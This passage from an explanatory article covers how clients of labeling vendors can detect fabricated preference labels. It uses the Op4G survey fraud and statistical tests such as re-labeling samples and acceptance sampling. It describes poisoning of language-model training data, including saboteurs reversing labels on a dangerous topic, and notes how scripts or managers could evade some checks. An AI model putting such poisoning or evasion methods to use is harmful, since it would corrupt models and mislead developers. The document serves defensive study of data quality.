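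That result doesn't show that fabricated data are harmless. Victorson may have received few false responses, or the false ones may have been similar enough to the real ones to leave the averages unchanged. He could not have found out from the original file. Fabricated preference labels could also leave a language model's average quality unchanged while making it worse on a few dangerous topics.

Other clients could not determine as clearly whether their data were false. In June 2026, a medical journal retracted a 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer. The researchers could not establish that they had received false data, but they no longer trusted their conclusions. A team at the University of Chicago had used Op4G to survey 3,200 people for two studies. When Retraction Watch asked about the studies, the university replied that it would take any appropriate steps.

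Victorson knew two of the perpetrators personally and had been pleased with the quality of an earlier survey in 2013. Prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2014, so it may well have been genuine. A developer could make the same mistake by checking a vendor's first delivery carefully and trusting all the later ones.

### Looking for fabrication in the data

Survey researchers have developed statistical tests to detect invented interviews. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins (2016) look for near-duplicates, which an interviewer might create by copying a real interview and changing a few answers. Their program compares each respondent with all the others and records the highest share of identical answers. They argue that few respondents in a genuine survey should match someone else on more than 85% of the questions. When they applied the test to 1,008 national surveys, nearly one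 in five had at least 5% of respondents above 85%.

Researchers at the Pew Research Center, which runs surveys in many countries, replied that the test would flag honest data. Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) found in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* that high matches become more common with fewer questions, fewer possible answers, more respondents, or a population whose members hold similar views. A high match is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove fraud.

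Pew's objection is even stronger for preference labels. Suppose 20 honest annotators all label the same 25 comparisons, and each pair agrees 73% of the time. To exceed 85%, a pair must match on at least 22 comparisons, which happens by chance about 6% of the time. Each annotator has 19 chances to match a colleague that closely, so the test would flag about 14 of the 20. The test can't be used in the running example, because a typical pair of annotators shares only one or two comparisons.

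Near-duplicate analysis is more useful when annotators write text. Two people rarely write the same long explanation for a choice, so a hundred explanations that differ by only a few words deserve attention. But an innocent annotator may have reused a template, and someone who writes each false explanation separately leaves no duplicates. The test would also miss labels that a script chose independently for each comparison.

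A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research has reviewed methods of preventing and detecting falsification. Besides analyzing the data statistically, survey organizations can observe interviews or contact respondents again to ask whether the interview took place. Contacting people again works well for labels, because the client can ask annotators to repeat some of their own work.

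Suppose an annotator's code appears beside 25 second labels. A client representative meets the annotator, confirms their identity, and asks them to judge the same comparisons without seeing the earlier answers. If people match their own earlier choices 97% of the time, as in the example of one person with two accounts, an annotator who made the original labels will repeat about 24 of the 25. If someone else made them, the annotator can be expected to match about 18. The annotator may also say they have never seen this kind of task.

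A dishonest manager who knows which comparisons are coming can defeat this test by telling the annotator what to choose. Honest annotators may also change their minds, especially after months or a change in the guidelines. The client should therefore choose the comparisons itself at the last moment and allow for the time that has passed.

### Re-labeling a random sample

Victorson had to collect all his data again because he needed a clean dataset. A developer that only wants to test a report can re-label a small random sample of comparisons from the delivered file. People independent of the vendor label the sample using the same guidelines, without seeing the vendor's labels. The developer then counts how often the new labels match the delivered ones.

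The client can test the vendor's claim of 91% agreement without the vendor's log by having outside annotators of similar skill relabel 100 delivered items, or 1% of the order. If the claim were true, about 91 of the new labels should match the delivered ones. Agreement in the true records was 73%, so about 73 would match. The client could accept the claim only if at least 83 labels match. A vendor with a true rate of 91% would fail this test about once in 300 tries, and one with a true rate of 73% would pass about once in 75.

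Smaller differences need larger samples. A standard approximation for the number of items is

n = [(z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the match rate the report implies, and p₁ is a lower rate the client wants to be able to detect. Setting z_α to 1.645 limits the risk of rejecting a true report to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a match rate of p₁. This is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

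| Match rate if the report is true | Real match rate | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 73% | About 23 |
| 95% | 92% | 383 |
| 73% | 70.7% | About 2,340 |

The approximation is rough for a sample of only 23 items, and a sample of 100 gives a much lower risk of error. The last row describes a vendor that honestly reports 73% agreement but has replaced a tenth of the delivered labels with random ones. Random labels match an outside annotator's half the time, so the overall match rate falls by only 2.3 percentage points. Mixing false data with real data, as the conspirators at Op4G did, makes the fraud far harder to detect.

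If the false labels come from a few accounts, the client can find them with fewer items. Labels from an account that chooses at random would match outside annotators 50% of the time instead of 73%. Detecting that difference takes about 25 items per account, or about 1,000 items for all 40 accounts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about two honest accounts would fail by chance, so the client should retest any failing account with new comparisons.

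A small random sample is also poor at finding sabotage on a single topic. If saboteurs reversed 500 of the 10,000 labels, a random sample of 100 would contain only about five of them. The client should therefore sample each sensitive topic separately. Half of the 1,000 comparisons about breaking into computers had reversed labels, so outside annotators would match about 50 of 100 labels sampled from that topic, instead of 73.

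### Accepting or rejecting a batch

The rule of 83 matches in 100 is an example of acceptance sampling, which factories use to decide whether to accept a shipment of parts. The buyer chooses a sample size and a maximum number of defects that together limit both the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of accepting a bad one.

In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie and colleagues (2024) propose acceptance sampling for labels. They found that it can need up to 50% fewer items than estimating the error rate, with the same statistical guarantees, because the client only has to decide whether to accept the labels. In the running example, estimating the match rate to within three percentage points would take about 840 items, but 100 are enough to reject the claim of 91%.

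The client can save more by stopping as soon as the result is certain. With a limit of 17 mismatches, it can stop at the 18th, which would come after about 67 items on average if the true match rate were 73%. The client must set the limit in advance, because adding items until it gets the answer it wants would itself be selective reporting.

Rejecting a batch in this way doesn't show that anyone falsified anything, because checking individual items regularly finds ordinary defects. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for testing AI systems, found defects in individual tasks, but those defects aren't evidence of fraud by the people who made the tasks.

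### The skill of the outside annotators

All these sample sizes are valid only if the outside annotators are about as skilled as the vendor's. Suppose the vendor's reported 91% agreement is true and its annotators are right 95% of the time, but the client hires people who are right only 84% of the time. They would match about 81% of the vendor's labels, and an honest vendor would fail the test more often than not.

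The client can guard against this by having two outside annotators label each comparison independently. How often they agree with each other shows how much agreement to expect from people of their skill on this task.

| Outside annotators match each other | They match the vendor's labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 91% | The vendor's report is plausible |
| 73% | 73% | The vendor's labels are about as good as the outsiders', but its 91% needs another explanation |
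| 91% | 73% | The vendor's labels are worse, and right only about 76% of the time |
| 73% | 50% | The vendor's labels are no better than random choices |

These explanations assume that each comparison has a right answer and that the vendor's annotators and the outsiders make mistakes independently. For sensitive topics, the client's own experts should judge a small set of comparisons to check whether the two groups share a bias.

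The outsiders can also help test whether the vendor's second labels were real. Genuine disagreements tend to fall on hard comparisons, which outside annotators will also find hard. If a script chose the 88 disagreements at random, they will be no harder than the rest. The client could have both outsiders label all 88, plus 88 comparisons on which the vendor recorded agreement. If the outsiders agreed with each other on 55% of the first set and 75% of the second, the disagreements would look genuine. Equal rates would be suspicious but not conclusive, since honest annotators also disagree because of slips. A cleverer script could pass this test by placing its disagreements on the hard comparisons.

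Re-labeling is almost useless for checking whether reviews took place. If reviewers corrected 40 of 2,000 labels, the match rate with outside annotators across all 2,000 would rise by only about 1.4 percentage points. Detecting a change that small would require comparing more labels than the vendor claims to have reviewed. Re-labeling also doesn't show who made the labels, since an AI model's choices could match outside annotators as often as a person's would.

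### Other protections against fabricated records

Re-labeling works best with measures that show where the labels came from:

| Protection | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-labeling | Evidence of how good the delivered labels are | Labels from an AI model, and invented reviews |
| Client-run software | A log that the vendor's managers can't rewrite | People or scripts submitting false work through real accounts |
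| Identity checks | Evidence that each account belongs to a different person | Someone else using a verified person's account |
| Protected whistleblowing | Knowledge of who ordered the fabrication and how | Fraud that no willing witness knows about |

Client-run software slows fabrication, because someone has to submit each false label through a real account, but it doesn't prevent it. Op4G's ants completed the surveys through their own links, so an accurate submission log would have recorded them as ordinary participants.

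Identity checks are meant to catch what the log can't show. A client that had met a random sample of Op4G's supposed patients would have had a much better chance of discovering the ants. A labeling client can also have an auditor compare the vendor's payroll with the log. The vendor probably paid nobody for second labels that a script invented, and if a few people ran many accounts, the payments may lead to them. Investigators in the Op4G case recovered emails, data and invoices from both companies, and the conspirators' spreadsheets had a separate tab for each ant.

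A whistleblower can reveal facts that the delivered records don't contain. Senior managers took part in the Op4G fraud, so a complaint to the company's leadership could have gone to the people responsible. A labeling client should therefore give workers, including those at subcontractors, a way to contact it or an independent investigator directly. The contract can forbid retaliation and state that confidentiality agreements don't prevent anyone from reporting false data. Workers who depend on the vendor for their income may still stay silent, and some may never learn that labels they didn't make were submitted under their accounts.

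A tip may also be mistaken or malicious, so the client should test it before acting against the vendor. If the tip names an account, re-labeling about 25 of that account's comparisons would show whether its labels are better than chance. Without the tip, the client would have to re-label about 1,000 comparisons to test all 40 accounts.
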